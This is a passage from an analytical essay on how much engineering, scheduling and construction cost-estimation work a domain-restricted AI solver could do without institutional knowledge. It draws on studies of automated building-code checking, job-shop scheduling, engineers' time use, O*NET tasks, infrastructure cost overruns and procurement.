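The percentages therefore measure how much of a regulation someone could hand to a restricted system after reading it, not how much the system could deal with alone. Without knowledge of institutions, the system could hardly begin, because it could not tell the computable clauses from the others. Someone would still have to read the regulation first, even if it were 100 per cent computable.

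Readers may have to consult many other publications, since the five British healthcare documents refer 385 times to 158 others. When several experts on the New Zealand team translated the same text, they produced different versions and had to agree on templates. They also had to distinguish between senses of simple words such as "under", which describes a different relation when a drain is under a building than when one structural member is under another.

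A single interpretation of a code can serve many designs, as with the 500 drainage pipes under one county's rules, but only until the code changes. Zhang, Nisbet and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of rule representations for automated compliance checking in healthcare buildings*, note that regulators revise such documents every few years and that domain experts then have to revise the interpretations. They cite an estimate from CORENET, Singapore's electronic system for building submissions, that interpretation takes up to 30 per cent of the time needed to implement a check.

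### How ARCHER divides the work

Newer AI systems can take over much of the programming. In *ARCHER*, Anand, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. The system uses language models to write programs that check building models against regulations. One of its test rules requires parking spaces to be at least 2.4 metres wide and 4.8 metres long.

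Human experts do the first part by writing a "rule interpretation", a plain-language account of the rule's logic, including which objects it covers, what is exempt and when a person should decide. For the parking rule, they specify that an object with an unrecognised type gets the label "alert", because someone needs to correct the building model. Spaces on level 1 or above are exempt. A space with a side of 10 metres or more gets the label "manual check", since it is more likely to be a modelling error than a real parking space. After these checks, the program compares the dimensions with the minimum and returns "pass" or "fail". The experts also prepare two building models for each rule and label the relevant objects in both with the correct outcomes.

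Three AI agents then write the checker. A planner drafts an approach, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator runs it on the first building model and compares the results with the experts' labels. The generator revises the code for up to 30 rounds, stopping early if the program matches every label, and the evaluator can ask for a new plan up to twice. Finally, the researchers run the program on a second model that the agents haven't seen. The second model contains some traps, such as a parking space on a sloping floor that is 5.05 metres long but only about 4.6 metres when measured from above.

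Anand and colleagues tested this on ten requirements with four language models. They measured accuracy as the share of objects, out of all those labelled by either the experts or the program, that both gave the same label. Mean accuracy was 0.47 with a single agent that had no access to the practice model and 0.85 with the full system. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, reached 0.98 at an average cost of $4.59 per requirement, while a small model on a single local machine reached 0.56. Requirements about a single object were generally easier than those about relations between objects, such as tracing a sewer line between manholes.

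These are good results for programming, but they provide little evidence of how well the agents read regulations. In every version of the experiment, including the one that scored 0.47, the agents began with the experts' interpretation. The $4.59 cost also excludes the experts' time, as Anand and colleagues acknowledge. They treat each rule separately, so the system wouldn't notice the sort of contradiction found in New Zealand.

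Some of the remaining ambiguity is geometric. The parking rule doesn't specify how to measure the width of a space. Anand and colleagues compare four reasonable methods, and none gives the right clear width when a column sticks out into the space. They argue that any fixed procedure will miss some of the ways people can draw the same layout, so they treat "manual check" as a legitimate result that more engineering can't eliminate.

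For a restricted system, a finished checker could serve as a rule evaluator, in which the solver proposes a car park and the checker returns a label for each space. The manual-check label would be awkward to handle, because treating it as a failure would rule out some good designs, while treating it as a pass may lead the solver towards the odd layouts that the checker can't assess. The safest option is to pause and ask a person, which is slow if the solver is trying thousands of layouts.

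The developers would also have to hide the checker's code from the solver. ARCHER's checker for motorcycle parking contains a street address and a list of permitted uses for parking bays, because the rule applies to a particular site. A solver that can only submit designs and receive labels gets much less of this information than one that can read the file.

### Language models as readers of codes

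An unrestricted language model could do at least part of the experts' reading. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on Hong Kong's fire safety code. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and two architects and a fire engineer corrected them, leaving 400 multiple-choice and 100 open questions. One open question concerns an 80-customer restaurant whose main exit door swings inwards. The expected answer is that the door is not allowed, because doors serving more than 30 people must open in the direction of escape.

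When the prompt named Hong Kong, the proprietary models answered between 79.5 and 90 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Naming the jurisdiction usually helped: Grok-4's score rose from 83.75 to 90 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5's from 81.25 to 86, although Qwen Plus's fell by about two points. Without being told which code applies, a model trained on fire engineering will sometimes give an answer that is right for another city but wrong for Hong Kong.

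Professionals rated four models' answers to the open questions, including answers from Gemini 3 both with and without extended reasoning. The five sets of answers averaged between 57 and 66 out of 100 for accuracy, on a scale where an answer that omits critical information scores 60. Each set scored at least seven points higher for clarity than for accuracy, so wrong answers were often clearly written.

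These scores probably understate what current AI can do. The prompts named the code but didn't include its text, so they mostly tested memory, and much stronger models are now available. One of those models, given the text, should do considerably better on a question like the one about the restaurant door.

But better models won't remove all of the difficulty. Qiu and colleagues excluded 32 of the 100 open questions from the human evaluation because the professionals disagreed too much about the answers. They add that even Hong Kong's Buildings Department may interpret a provision in different ways. On such questions, there may be no single correct constraint for a model to extract until an official chooses an interpretation.

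A language model can also hand a question to software that already contains the rules. *Automatic Building Code Review* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) connects language models to COMcheck, the US Department of Energy's program for checking buildings against energy codes. The researchers asked how much lighting power a 500-square-metre bank is allowed under the 2022 edition of ASHRAE 90.1, a widely used American energy standard. The model worked out the inputs and called COMcheck, which returned 3,019 watts. A lighting designer could give a solver that number as an upper limit without mentioning banks or the standard.

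Wan and colleagues also tried having a model look up passages of the code and reason from them, and concluded that calling the rule program was more rigorous. They support this with demonstrations rather than tests on a large set of buildings, but the conclusion is plausible for any rule that someone has already encoded.

Even here, the answer can depend on which edition of the standard the local authority enforces, because the metric and imperial editions are not exact translations of each other. The imperial edition has a threshold of 25,000 square feet, which is about 2,323 square metres, but the metric edition rounds it to 2,300. A building of 2,310 square metres is therefore above the threshold in the metric edition and below it in the imperial one. The AI agent converts the units directly, which Wan and colleagues acknowledge can introduce slight discrepancies.

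## Field studies: how engineers and schedulers spend their time

A building code gives people a document to start from, but many of a factory's requirements are known only to people in other departments, so whoever plans the work has to ask them.

*Job-Shop Scheduling* (Fox, Allen and Strohm, 1982), a paper about an early AI scheduling program called ISIS, reports a study of how schedulers spent their time at a Westinghouse plant that made turbine components. The plant was a job shop, a factory where each order takes its own route through a shared set of machines, and its schedulers decided which order went on which machine and when. The schedulers spent 10 to 20 per cent of their time building schedules and the other 80 to 90 per cent on constraint finding, which mostly meant talking to other employees about anything that might affect an order.

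If a scheduler spends a share c of the working day finding constraints, and a perfect solver did the rest instantly, the scheduler could handle at most 1/c times as many orders. That is 1.25 times as many when c is 0.8, and 1.11 times as many when c is 0.9. A tool that halved the time spent finding constraints but did none of the scheduling would help more, allowing 1.67 times as many orders when c is 0.8 and 1.82 times as many when c is 0.9.

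This counts only the schedulers' hours. A plant may well gain more from a better schedule, through fewer late orders and idle machines, than it pays its schedulers, but the conversations have to happen either way.

Fox, Allen and Strohm sorted the constraints into four categories. Physical constraints are limits on what the equipment can do, such as a milling machine that is too short for a long turbine blade. They would hold in any plant that owned the machine. Organisational goals, such as due dates and limits on unfinished stock, hold because a customer or manager set them. The other two categories can have physical or organisational causes. Gating constraints are conditions for starting an operation. Some are physical, since a worker can't polish a blade before someone has cut it, but others depend on whether another department has delivered the tools and material. Preferences, for example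 for one machine over another, may be a foreman's habit or reflect a difference in quality that nobody has measured.

Only one of the four categories is purely physical, but a solver could take most of the others as values. For example, a due date is a number, and a preference can be a penalty in the objective function. The schedulers had difficulty because these values were scattered around the plant and kept changing, much as Hayek described.

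The 80 to 90 per cent figure comes from one plant more than forty years ago, and such a round range is presumably an estimate. Software in modern factories records orders, stock and machine breakdowns, so some of those conversations are probably unnecessary now.

### Why few factories match the textbook

In the textbook version of the job-shop problem, somebody has already done the constraint finding. Each job is a fixed list of operations, and each operation needs a particular machine for a known time p. The solver chooses a start time s for every operation so that

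s(next operation) ≥ s(this operation) + p(this operation)

within each job, and so that no machine does two things at once. Usually it tries to finish the last job as early as possible.

McKay, Safayeni and Buzacott (1988), in *Job-Shop Scheduling Theory*, compared job-shop scheduling theory with practice in a preliminary field study. They concluded that the theory applies only where the situation is fundamentally static and behaves like the model. Van der Krogt, Little and Simonis (2009), in *Scheduling in the Real World*, drew similar lessons from building scheduling systems for industry. The factories they worked with had extra constraints from promises to clients, regulations or the production process itself. A factory might also want its schedule to reflect opinions about which workers are reliable.

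Van der Krogt and colleagues summarise later field studies in which schedulers tried to change the problem they were given. They tried to get more short-term capacity, change what was about to be shipped, or alter a machine's tooling, and they used many rules of thumb to spot trouble early. In the notation used earlier, they were changing g and θ as well as choosing x. A solver could work out that an extra shift on Thursday would keep four orders from being late, but someone with standing in the factory would have to arrange the shift.

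The objective is often missing too. Van der Krogt and colleagues worked with a factory that was reorganising into separate teams, each making its own range of mobile-network equipment. The factory wanted few teams, but it also wanted each team to make few kinds of product, and nobody could say how to weigh one aim against the other. So the researchers drew small example schedules. One used three teams with a single product group each, while another finished just as early with two teams that each handled two groups. The company chose the first while the teams were still learning, and the second for afterwards. That decision depended on how fast people learn a new routine, but the researchers had to give the solver only the resulting preference.

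Solvers can also help find constraints. Van der Krogt and colleagues build a rough prototype early in each project, and users commonly point out errors in its schedules caused by a constraint they forgot to mention. Comparing the prototype's schedules with the factory's old ones also helps show which supposedly strict constraints the factory has been breaking.

This helps restricted systems, because the solver's mistakes can be informative even if it knows nothing about the factory, but a person has to notice them. A scheduler who has run the same factory for years will probably notice a schedule that sends a client's order to the wrong machine, but might not notice a subtle flaw in a plan covering thousands of operations. Human schedulers also recognise wrong or missing entries in the order system and work around them, whereas a scheduling program needs a separate check on its inputs.

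Some of the mismatch between textbook and factory has nothing to do with institutions, however. One of van der Krogt and colleagues' projects was for a maker of contact lenses. The factory first makes moulds and then casts lenses in them, which looks like an ordinary two-step job shop. But fresh moulds have to stabilise before use, and they later degrade, so the casting has to start within a certain window:

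a ≤ s(casting) − finish(moulding) ≤ b

The textbook problem requires only that this gap not be negative. Standard algorithms couldn't guarantee that a schedule would stay within the window, so the researchers had to write a specialised algorithm. A system trained on materials science might be better able than a general scheduler to check for this constraint. Institutions therefore cause only part of the difference between scheduling theory and practice.

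Researchers' choice of problems also explains some of the gap. *A conceptual framework of the applicability of production scheduling* (Romero-Silva, Santos and Hurtado-Hernández, 2022) cites a 1997 review of research on flow shops, where every order follows the same sequence of machines. The reviewers classed fewer than 3 per cent of the studies as grounded in the real world. Romero-Silva and colleagues also blame the habit of treating scheduling as a single decision, when schedulers actually keep monitoring the factory and revising the plan.

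They mainly argue that classical scheduling does suit some factories. They rate each factory on the complexity of its scheduling problem and on its dynamism, meaning how unpredictably its situation changes. They propose measuring dynamism as a weighted sum of six things: the predictability of demand and of each job's route, the randomness of processing times, the frequency of breakdowns, the stability of due dates and the pattern of new orders. Breakdowns and processing times are largely physical, while the other four depend mostly on customers. They expect a detailed schedule built in advance to work well in a "smooth" shop, their term for one with high complexity and low dynamism.

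One example is a company that makes bricks for the furnace walls of steelworks. The critical step is pressing powder into bricks on one of five presses. Whenever a press switches to a different material or size, workers have to reset it, which takes longer when the difference is bigger. The scheduler's main task is to put the week's batches in an order that avoids long resets without making deliveries late. A solver would need the list of batches, the reset times, the due dates and updates on what had come in and gone out, but no information about steelworks or the company's managers.

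Even this factory had some orders that arrived without notice, and its scheduler dealt with rush jobs and breakdowns every day. Romero-Silva and colleagues propose a method for the brick maker based on these characteristics, which are weaker evidence than a trial would be. Stability can also remove the need for a solver. At another company they studied, which makes industrial refrigeration equipment, one production line makes four standard products in the same repeating cycle, so nobody has to schedule it. The other line builds custom equipment, with orders that take from two days to four weeks, and does need scheduling.

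A restricted scheduler would find it easiest to work in smooth shops. These shops may be getting rarer, since Romero-Silva and colleagues describe a general shift in manufacturing from stable mass production towards customised orders.

### How engineers divide their time

Coordination is a large part of a scheduler's job, so schedulers may be an extreme case. Trevelyan and Tilli (2008) surveyed a broader group in *Longitudinal Study of Australian Engineering Graduates*. They recruited 192 engineers, about 60 per cent of one university's graduating class of 2006, and sent them a questionnaire every few months. About six months into their first jobs, the graduates estimated how many hours a week they spent on each of 18 activities, choosing from ranges such as two to five hours. Trevelyan and Tilli converted the answers into shares of each person's total hours.

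On average, the graduates spent about 60 per cent of their time interacting with other people, roughly 32 per cent face to face or by telephone and 28 per cent through messages and documents. Calculation, simulation and data analysis took 9.2 per cent, and design and coding another 6.5 per cent. The time spent on technical work varied a lot between fields. Electrical and electronic engineers reported spending 3.3 per cent of their time on calculation, compared with 17.8 per cent for a mixed group that included petroleum, mining and environmental engineers.

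These estimates are recollections from new graduates of one Australian university. They add up to an average of 55 hours a week, more than the 49 or so the graduates actually worked, perhaps because a meeting on a building site could be counted twice. A small pilot group with two to five years' experience gave similar answers, so the pattern may not be limited to new graduates.

For *Design Engineers and Technical Professionals at Work*, Allard, Levine and Tenopir (2008) had observers shadow 103 engineers at four American and two Indian technology companies, so the results did not depend on the engineers' memories. The observers usually watched from nine to five and recorded what the engineers did in ten-minute blocks. The engineers spent 25.6 per cent of the 593.5 hours observed on "information events", which meant using software, the internet or printed material. The share was 42.2 per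 cent at one software developer and averaged 23.9 per cent at the other five companies.

The quarter of the day counted as information time covered more than looking things up. Software use made up 73 to 92 per cent of it, depending on the company, and included writing code and running simulations in design programs. The internet category included checking cricket scores. Allard and colleagues reported e-mail separately, so the figure excludes it. The companies' managers chose which engineers to put forward, and may have picked their best workers.

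Neither study measured dependence on institutions, and their figures are only a rough guide to it. An engineer at the medical-device company asked colleagues to help him find a component's blueprint. Trevelyan and Tilli would count this as interaction, but the engineer wanted to know about a physical object. They also mention judging whether a beam is straight enough for its purpose, where the standard often exists only in people's minds. Conversely, an engineer calculating a beam's strength alone may be using a dozen values from a national code. The share of engineering time that depends on institutions could therefore be well below 60 per cent or somewhat above it.

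The graduates described a range of jobs. One was building numerical models of new canal systems. Another was working mainly on budgets and "interacting with people to get the appropriate information from them", which is close to what the Westinghouse schedulers did.

The survey is more informative about what a solver could take over directly. A solver that did all the calculation, simulation, data analysis, design and coding would replace about 16 per cent of these graduates' working time. It would presumably also save some of the time they spend writing and checking documents, since many of those documents report technical results.

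### Sorting the tasks of two occupations

Time-use categories such as "meetings" do not show what the work is about. The US Department of Labor's O*NET database is more useful here because it lists the tasks in each occupation. *Civil Engineers*, a careers page that draws on version 28 of O*NET, lists 17 tasks, and O*NET OnLine's *Cost Estimators* lists 15.

O*NET doesn't record how a task depends on institutions, so the sorting below is original, and another reader would probably move several entries. Each task goes under the most demanding kind of dependence it normally involves. Tasks that need only measurements, quantities and prices count under value. Rule covers work that follows outside standards or set procedures, and it includes design tasks because codes determine which checks apply. Judgement covers tasks that depend on what particular people want or will accept. Authority covers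 directing others or making commitments for an organisation.

| Dependence | Civil engineers | Cost estimators |
|---|---|---|
| Value, or none | 6 tasks: computing loads and flows; surveying; estimating quantities and costs; analysing maps and survey data; testing soils and materials; finding ways to cut pollution from manufacturing | 9 tasks: estimating from blueprints; estimating for the choice of vendors; estimating for management; collecting past costs; comparing costs with bids; comparing making with buying; studying standard hours and costs; visiting sites; surveying sites remotely |
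| Rule | 5 tasks: inspecting sites against standards; designing environmentally sound structures; designing transport or water systems; designing waste disposal; cleaning up contaminated sites | 2 tasks: setting up cost-reporting procedures; preparing regular cost statements |
| Judgement | 4 tasks: preparing public reports; advising managers; studying traffic and environmental impact; planning for environmental risks | 3 tasks: discussing changes to estimates; consulting clients and vendors; keeping a directory of suppliers |
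| Authority | 2 tasks: directing engineering work; managing a site | 1 task: running tenders and negotiations |

Fifteen of the 32 tasks depend on institutions for no more than a value. Some tasks are hard to categorise. "Transport or water systems" covers both a culvert, which is mostly hydraulics, and a city's transit network, which involves many political choices. The directory of suppliers fits no category well because it consists entirely of organisations' names. It is placed under judgement because somebody has to decide which suppliers to include.

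The knowledge O*NET lists for each job roughly fits this split. West Virginia University's *Civil Engineers*, a careers page with O*NET information, includes laws, legal codes and agency rules in what civil engineers need to know. O*NET OnLine lists mathematics, accounting and construction for cost estimators, but not law.

How much of each job a restricted system could do depends heavily on how one treats the tasks that depend on a rule. Such a system could do them, but only after somebody had supplied the rule or built a rule evaluator. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, face a similar problem in measuring how many workers current AI could affect. They had seven AI models judge 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks from O*NET. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose system could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality, and 0 if no such gain is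 possible. If the gain would require extra software, deeper integration with an organisation's systems or access to its internal data, the task scores δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1. (Tasks that depend on visual ability get the same score.)

Mouchel and colleagues set δ at one half to match an influential 2023 index, but they stress that no data can determine the right value. Changing δ can change whether their index counts more or fewer exposed workers than the 2023 index.

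The same device works for the table. Give a task 1 if it depends at most on a value, δ if it depends on a rule, and 0 otherwise. The scores are then

civil engineers: (6 + 5δ) / 17

cost estimators: (9 + 2δ) / 15

A restricted system could do 35 per cent of civil engineers' tasks if rule evaluators get no credit, and 65 per cent if they get full credit. For cost estimators, the range is 60 to 73 per cent. Someone who expects software to encode most regulations soon should therefore be much more optimistic about using such a system in civil engineering than someone who doesn't, even if they agree on every entry in the table.

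The estimators' score overstates how much of their work the solver could do. Three of their nine tasks in the top row (collecting past costs, visiting sites and surveying them remotely) gather the numbers the solver would need, so somebody or something else would have to do them. Without those three, the lower figure falls from 60 to 40 per cent. The scores also count all tasks equally, whereas Mouchel and colleagues weight them by estimated working time. Weighting might lower the estimators' score further, since every cost estimator in O*NET's survey uses e-mail daily and 80 per cent use the telephone daily.

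Professionals' opinions of general-purpose AI suggest what the restriction would lose. *Socio-technical assessment of generative AI integration in architecture, engineering, and construction* (Xiong, Netser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 162 people in 13 O*NET occupations. Respondents rated how suitable generative AI was for the activities in their own job, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1. Compliance managers, who work mostly with regulations and procedures, had the highest average rating, 0.22, followed by architectural and civil drafters at 0.16. Building inspectors averaged −0.31 and construction labourers −0.89.

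So compliance managers, the occupation with the highest rating, would find a system without institutional knowledge nearly useless. Their lead over drafters is small, though, and could easily be due to chance. Xiong and colleagues did not draw their sample at random, and its largest groups were researchers, architects and civil engineers, so the compliance managers' average may rest on only a few people. The respondents' impressions were also of the tools available between May and November 2024, which were much weaker than today's.

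## Cost estimation and procurement: evidence from project records

Most of the tasks that O*NET lists for cost estimators depend on institutions only for numbers, such as wages, prices and past costs. But those numbers can greatly change the estimated total, even when the design stays the same.

### The parts of an estimate

An estimator starts with quantities from the design, such as tonnes of asphalt or metres of pipe, and multiplies each by a unit price. The unit price covers both the material and the work of putting it in place. The estimator then adds overheads, such as supervision and insurance, and an allowance for delay and other risks. The total is

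C = (1 + h) × (1 + r) × Σ q × (p + w/v)

where the sum runs over all the items. For each item, q is the quantity, p the price of the material per unit, w the hourly cost of the crew and its machines, and v the quantity they install in an hour. The overhead and risk allowances, h and r, are fractions.

Suppose a state wants to resurface five miles of flat two-lane road with an inch of new asphalt. *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs* (Liscow, Nober and Slattery, 2024) used this job as the standard case in a survey of American states. If each lane is 12 feet wide, the new layer weighs about 3,450 tonnes. The other figures below are illustrative and describe two imaginary states.

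| Term | State A | State B | What determines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt (q) | 3,450 tonnes | 3,450 tonnes | Dimensions and density |
| Price of asphalt (p) | $90 per tonne | $110 per tonne | Local suppliers |
| Crew and machines (w) | $1,500 per hour | $1,500 per hour | Local wages and hire rates |
| Output (v) | 100 tonnes per hour | 50 tonnes per hour | Machinery and permitted hours |
| Overheads (h) | 30% | 45% | Insurance, paperwork, supervision |
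| Risk (r) | 15% | 25% | Past delays and changes |
| Total | $542,000 | $875,000 | |

State B pays 62 per cent more for the same road. Of the figures in the estimate, only the tonnage is purely physical. The crew's output is partly physical, because a paving machine has a top speed, but State B might allow lane closures only at night. The crew would then spend half of each shift putting out and collecting cones. An estimator who knew State B's asphalt price but used State A's figures for everything else would underestimate the cost by 26 per cent.

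A domain-restricted system could calculate the tonnage from the drawings and do all the arithmetic with the rest of the table, but without State B's column it would have to guess. Even the tonnage can depend on an institution's decision, since someone at the road agency chose to make the new layer an inch thick.

### Estimate classes and location factors

AACE International, a professional association of cost engineers, sorts estimates into five classes by how fully the project is defined. Alberta Infrastructure, a Canadian provincial department, explains that Class 5 is the least defined and Class 1 the most. The City of Winnipeg's *Cost Estimate Classification*, which follows the AACE system, puts the expected final cost of a project with complete design documents between 10 per cent below the estimate and 15 per cent above it. When the design is about 60 per cent complete, the range is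 −15 to +20 per cent. For Class 5, EPCLand, an engineering training site, gives a range of −50 to +100 per cent, so a project estimated at $10 million could cost between $5 million and $20 million.

A more complete design doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. According to AACE International's *Cost Estimate Classification System* (2020) for road and rail projects, many other variables and risks also affect accuracy.

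At the Class 5 stage the estimator usually has no list of items to price, so they make a parametric estimate by multiplying a measure of size, such as kilometres of track, by a typical cost. The US Federal Transit Administration keeps a database of 54 completed projects that planners can use for this. *The Federal Transit Administration's Capital Cost Database Analysis Study*, a summary by the Transit Costs Project, a research group at New York University, recommends the database for ballpark figures but not for detailed estimates.

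Estimators adapt an estimate from one place to another by multiplying it by a location factor, the ratio of typical costs in the two places. In the example, the factor from State A to State B is 1.62. A solver can use it without knowing anything about either state, but it is reliable only for jobs that meet the same local conditions. If State B allowed daytime work on a quiet rural road, the true ratio for that work would be 1.44, and the factor would make the estimate 12 per cent too high.

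The Class 5 range is probably the best accuracy a parametric estimate could achieve with no local data, since estimators normally know which country they are building in. *State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs* (Liscow, Slattery and Nober, 2025) analysed 1,733 highway projects in California, and its results give some idea of how much a crude physical description contributes. A statistical model that used only the district, the year and the quality of the managing engineers explained about 4 per cent of the variation in cost per mile. Adding the project's length and type of work raised this to 45 per cent, and then adding the county and the route raised it only to 46 per cent.

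A few physical facts explained about two-fifths of the variation. But all these projects came under the same state agency, so comparing them can't show what the agency's rules added to every one.

### Why similar projects cost different amounts

The same Californian records show how much the people in charge matter. The identity of the engineer explained 7 per cent of the variation in cost, though many engineers had managed only a few projects. Liscow and colleagues also measured engineers' quality by how much more they earned than their job title and the year would predict. Replacing a project head at the 25th percentile of quality with one at the 75th went with a 14 per cent lower cost, or $384,000 on the median project. (The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) describe this as a saving over projects run by consultants, but the comparison is between state employees.)

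When an extra 1 per cent of a district's engineers retired, the average cost of its new projects rose by 4.3 per cent. The effect on the median project was smaller and could have been due to chance, so a few expensive projects may account for much of the average increase. Liscow and colleagues suggest that experience is valuable partly because new employees don't know the many rules and specifications. If so, a good engineer contributes some knowledge that a restricted system would lack.

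Comparisons between states also reflect differences in procurement. For the 2024 paper, Liscow and colleagues surveyed officials and contractors about the standard resurfacing job and collected cost records for similar projects. Each additional bidder was associated with an 8.3 per cent lower cost, or about $460,000 on the average project. Each additional change order, a renegotiation of the work after the award, was associated with $25,000 more per lane-mile. They found no sign that corruption raised costs. These findings are correlations, and since most of the practices they examined had no clear relationship with cost, one or two of those that did may be coincidences. In a later summary, *Why Is US Transportation Infrastructure So Expensive to Build?* (2026), Liscow reports that an extra 50 pages in a state's basic contract template is associated with 10 per cent higher costs. The templates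 range from 45 to 382 pages.

Costs have differed even more between decades. Brooks and Liscow (2023), in *Infrastructure Costs*, compiled spending per mile over the history of the Interstate highways. Their companion paper, *Can America Reduce Highway Spending?*, reports that a new mile cost about $8.75 million until 1969 and about $25 million by the 1980s, in 2016 dollars. The increase was about the same after they adjusted for geography, which they did in case states had simply built the easy miles first. Labour and material prices also explained little of it.

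Rising incomes and house prices statistically explained about half of the increase. Richer residents may want quieter and less intrusive highways, or they may be better at getting them. Brooks and Liscow also found suggestive evidence that "citizen voice", the growing influence of the public on government decisions, raised costs. Liscow argues that permits themselves cost little, but that agencies build more than they otherwise would so a project can go ahead. In the formula, this raises q instead of p. An estimator working from the final drawings would price the extra work correctly without noticing that an institution had caused it, but one working from the length of the road would miss the extra work.

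Comparisons between countries show the largest gaps. The Transit Costs Project's *Understanding Transit Infrastructure Costs in American Cities* draws on a database of more than 900 rail projects in 59 countries, and on case studies of New York, Boston, Stockholm, Istanbul and Italian cities. New York pays about ten times as much as Italy. The researchers attribute this to several factors. They estimate that labour adds 50 per cent, procurement practices double the cost, and oversized and overdesigned construction, especially of stations, multiplies it by 2.5 to 3. Design and management add another 20 to 30 per cent, some of which may overlap with procurement. Together, these factors multiply the cost by between 7.5 and about 12. The estimates are the researchers' judgements, based on documents and hundreds of interviews, and the cities are at the extremes of the cost range.

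The largest of these factors is how much is built. Given the passenger numbers and safety requirements, a restricted system could probably design a much smaller station than New York usually builds, but the transit agency would still have to ask for one and accept it.

Estimators can go badly wrong even in an industry they know well, such as nuclear power. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined the costs of 107 American plants. In three of the four standard designs checked, the first plant was the cheapest, although industry guidelines assume that later plants will cost less.

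Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down the cost of one Westinghouse design into 61 accounts. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, site supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 per cent of the increase between 1976 and 1987. This figure doesn't measure the cost of regulation, because a government database from the period lists rework, poor scheduling and low morale as causes alongside new safety rules. For the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, the researchers attributed about 30 per cent of the cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and inspections interfering with the work on site. The biggest single cause after 1987 was a design change that made the steel shell five times thicker.

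The guidelines were least accurate about labour. At two recent sites, workers installed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the guidelines assumed. If an estimator expects a cubic metre of concrete to need $100 of material and $100 of labour, working at an eighth of the expected speed raises the labour cost to $800 and the total to $900, 4.5 times the estimate. A solver with a perfect model of the reactor would make the same mistake if it used the guidelines' installation rate.

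These records do not give a single figure for the share of costs due to institutions. Institutions seem to explain only a modest part of the cost difference between two Californian road jobs, but they could explain most of the tenfold gap between New York and Italy.

### Forecasting from past overruns

Planners may be able to correct for some of these effects without understanding them. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes reference class forecasting, a method based on ideas from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The forecaster identifies a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution.

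Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel that expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert in curriculum development, then estimated from memory that about 40 per cent of similar teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The forecast based on similar teams was much more accurate, although it used no information specific to the project.

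Flyvbjerg reports that transport projects overran their estimated costs by an average of 20.4 per cent for roads, 33.8 per cent for bridges and tunnels and 44.7 per cent for rail. He found no improvement over 70 years, and attributes the overruns to optimism and to deliberate underestimates by promoters competing for funds. In a class of 172 road projects, 80 per cent had overruns of no more than 32 per cent, so a planner who accepts a 20 per cent risk of exceeding the budget adds an uplift of 32 per cent to the estimate. For rail, the uplift is 57 per cent at the same risk and 40 per cent at a 50 per cent risk.

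The engineering firm Arup applied the rail uplifts to a proposed Edinburgh tram line in 2004. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25 per cent, for a total of about £320 million. With the uplifts, the project needed a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80 per cent chance.

This method looks well suited to a restricted system, because a single value contains the institutions' effects and the solver doesn't need to know why rail projects go over budget. But the uplifts correct for errors in estimates made by people, which reflect their local knowledge and bad habits. A restricted system would make different errors. It might not understate costs to win funding, but it could miss the night-work rule. Calculating an uplift for it would require a record of its own past estimates and the final costs.

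In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on the method in 2025 and found generally favourable results, with exceptions. For 420 public buildings in Turkey, the method improved on conventional estimates made before the design stage, but other statistical models did better once a detailed design existed. A long study of one large Danish project found no improvement. For 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank financed, using the method would have stopped some bad projects but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain.

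Choosing a reference class is very difficult. A broad class, such as all roads, mixes projects that have little in common, while a narrow one may contain too few for useful statistics. For nuclear plants there may never be enough. Somebody also has to decide which projects are comparable. This can depend on the country, its regulations and the form of contract, so selecting the data still requires institutional knowledge.

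Promoters can also adapt to the method. Cantarelli and colleagues cite warnings from several studies that a promoter who expects an uplift can submit a lower estimate. An uplift calculated from older projects would then be too small. Flyvbjerg himself worries that contractors will spend a larger reserve because it is there, and he recommends tight contracts and penalties for misleading forecasts.

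TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* quotes two other critics, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who call his sample unrepresentative and say that no evidence supports delusion or deception as the main cause of overruns. The dispute about causes matters less for forecasting than for reform, since a forecast depends only on the pattern continuing. The objection to the sample is more serious for forecasting, because a biased sample gives the wrong uplift whatever the cause.

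### Choosing between bids

When an American state resurfaces a road, its agency lists the quantity of each item needed. The list for one Arkansas project included 406 gallons of tack coat, which bonds layers of asphalt, and 5 tons of asphalt binder. Each contractor bids a unit price for each item, and the agency multiplies the prices by the quantities and adds up the results. Liscow and colleagues explain that the lowest total normally wins. Contractors know their own crews and suppliers, and the agency gets that knowledge through their prices, much as Hayek described.

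Public procurement law governs the steps around this calculation, including who may bid, how the buyer must treat bidders and who may award the contract. The European Union's 2014 procurement directive, for example, requires public buyers to treat bidders equally, exclude firms convicted of corruption and ask for an explanation before rejecting a suspiciously low bid. The buyer applies a rule to exclude a convicted firm but must use judgement to decide whether an explanation is convincing, and someone with authority must award the contract.

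Choosing the winning bids becomes much harder when firms can bid for combinations of contracts. Suppose a government wants meals for two districts. Firm P offers to serve both for $88 million, firm Q the first for $46 million and firm R the second for $45 million. P is cheapest, but if a rule requires at least two suppliers, the government must choose Q and R for $91 million, so the rule costs $3 million. The comparison is easy with two districts, but with 30 districts and thousands of overlapping bids it takes an integer program, an optimisation in which some variables, such as whether a bid is accepted (1) or rejected (0), must be whole numbers.

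### School meals in Chile

Chile's school assistance board, JUNAEB, used such a program to award its catering contracts, which covered about 1.3 million children. Each year the board auctioned about a third of the country's districts on three-year contracts. Epstein, Henríquez and colleagues (2002), in *A Combinational Auction Improves School Meals in Chile*, describe the model that they and the board introduced in 1997. In simplified form, it was

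minimise Σ cⱼ × mⱼ × xⱼ

subject to Σ xⱼ ≥ 1 over the bids that cover district i, for every district i

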